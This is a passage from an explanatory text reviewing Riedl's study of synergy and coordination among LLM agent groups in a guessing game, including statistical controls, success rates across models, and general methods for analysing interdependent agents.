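These tests need controls because small samples can easily show dependence that isn't there. If ten agents toss separate coins for 20 rounds, at most 20 of the 1,024 possible combinations will appear. Total correlation calculated directly from those rounds would be more than 5 bits, when the true value is zero. Riedl therefore compared each group with shuffled versions of its own record. One shuffle rearranged the rounds in short blocks, which breaks the links between successive rounds. Another exchanged guesses between agents within a round, which breaks the link between an agent and its habits. He also simulated agents that mechanically guess the middle of the remaining range, to measure how much synergy the game produces without coordination.

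On the pairwise test, about 32% of the groups showed synergy at a level that 5% should reach by luck. On the test based on the group's error, only about 3.5% did, which is no more than luck would produce, although Riedl found a highly significant result when he combined all the groups. The choice of control also reverses which conditions show synergy on the pairwise test. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three ranges instead of two and removed simple time trends, only the first two conditions showed synergy. When he instead compared the guesses with those of the mechanical guessers, only the third did. He prefers the second method because it rules out more explanations, and he attributes the first method's failure to detect synergy in the third condition to sparse data, which may be right.

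The instruction to think about others changed how the agents behaved. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents had this instruction, but three agents gave hardly any more information than the best two of them. Agents also differed from each other more consistently when they had personas, and even more consistently when Riedl added the instruction.

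Thinking about others didn't clearly help the groups win. For GPT-4.1, success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per condition, and the table shows how many groups succeeded.

| Model | Game only | With personas | With personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
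| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Adding the instruction to the personas lowered the success rate for three of the four models. The agents had access only to their own guesses and the group's feedback, so they had almost nothing to base a partner model on. Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in a loop of reasoning about what the others might be doing, until Riedl added a line telling it to repeat its last guess if it kept revising its guess.

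Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success among the GPT-4.1 groups, but groups with more of both tended to do better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this to illustrate that coordination requires a balance between acting alike and acting differently. This idea fits the game, where agents have to aim for the same total with different numbers. However, the evidence is one statistical interaction in one task, and Riedl acknowledges that synergy is hard to link to performance because groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop it.

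Synergy also doesn't show that the agents have to be explained jointly. Apart from the instructions, each agent's prompt contained only its own history and the feedback, so the others could influence it only through the feedback. An observer with every agent's response rule and complete history could therefore simulate the group one agent at a time. The tests find synergy partly because they use much less information, usually only whether each guess in the latest round was high or low. Riedl warns that synergy can arise in very simple systems and isn't evidence of sophisticated thinking.

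### Simulation, statistical tests and joint estimates

The best way to study interdependent agents depends on what the observer already knows. An observer who has the response rules, the interaction structure and any shared signals can simulate the group many times. The simulation reproduces dependence that nobody has described, because the simulated agents see the same signals and react to the same messages. It can give the probability of a bank run as well as the average number of withdrawals, and for weakly emergent behaviour there may be no quicker method. It will miss any channel of influence that the programmer left out, and if the agents' learning is chaotic, even a correct simulation can't forecast particular actions far ahead.

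Statistical tests are useful when the observer has records of what the agents did but doesn't know their rules. A test might show that two supposedly separate agents match far too often, but it can't show whether they share a signal, talk to each other or have similar memories, since all of these can leave the same pattern. To find out, the observer has to intervene, for example by blocking a suspected channel or giving the agents different random seeds. The tests also become harder as groups grow. Riedl examined only pairs and triples for part of his analysis because he had too few rounds to estimate the behaviour of all ten agents together.

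A joint estimate of the agents' hidden states is the most informative of these tools, but it usually takes the most computation. In the card example, it is the only one that records that the two cards are the same colour. If the observer later sees one card, the joint estimate gives the colour of the other, while two separate estimates would leave the probability of each colour at 50%. But ten agents with nine possible states each have about 3.5 billion joint possibilities. An observer who can uncover the missing messages, or find out what the agents' memories have in common, may need only 80 numbers.
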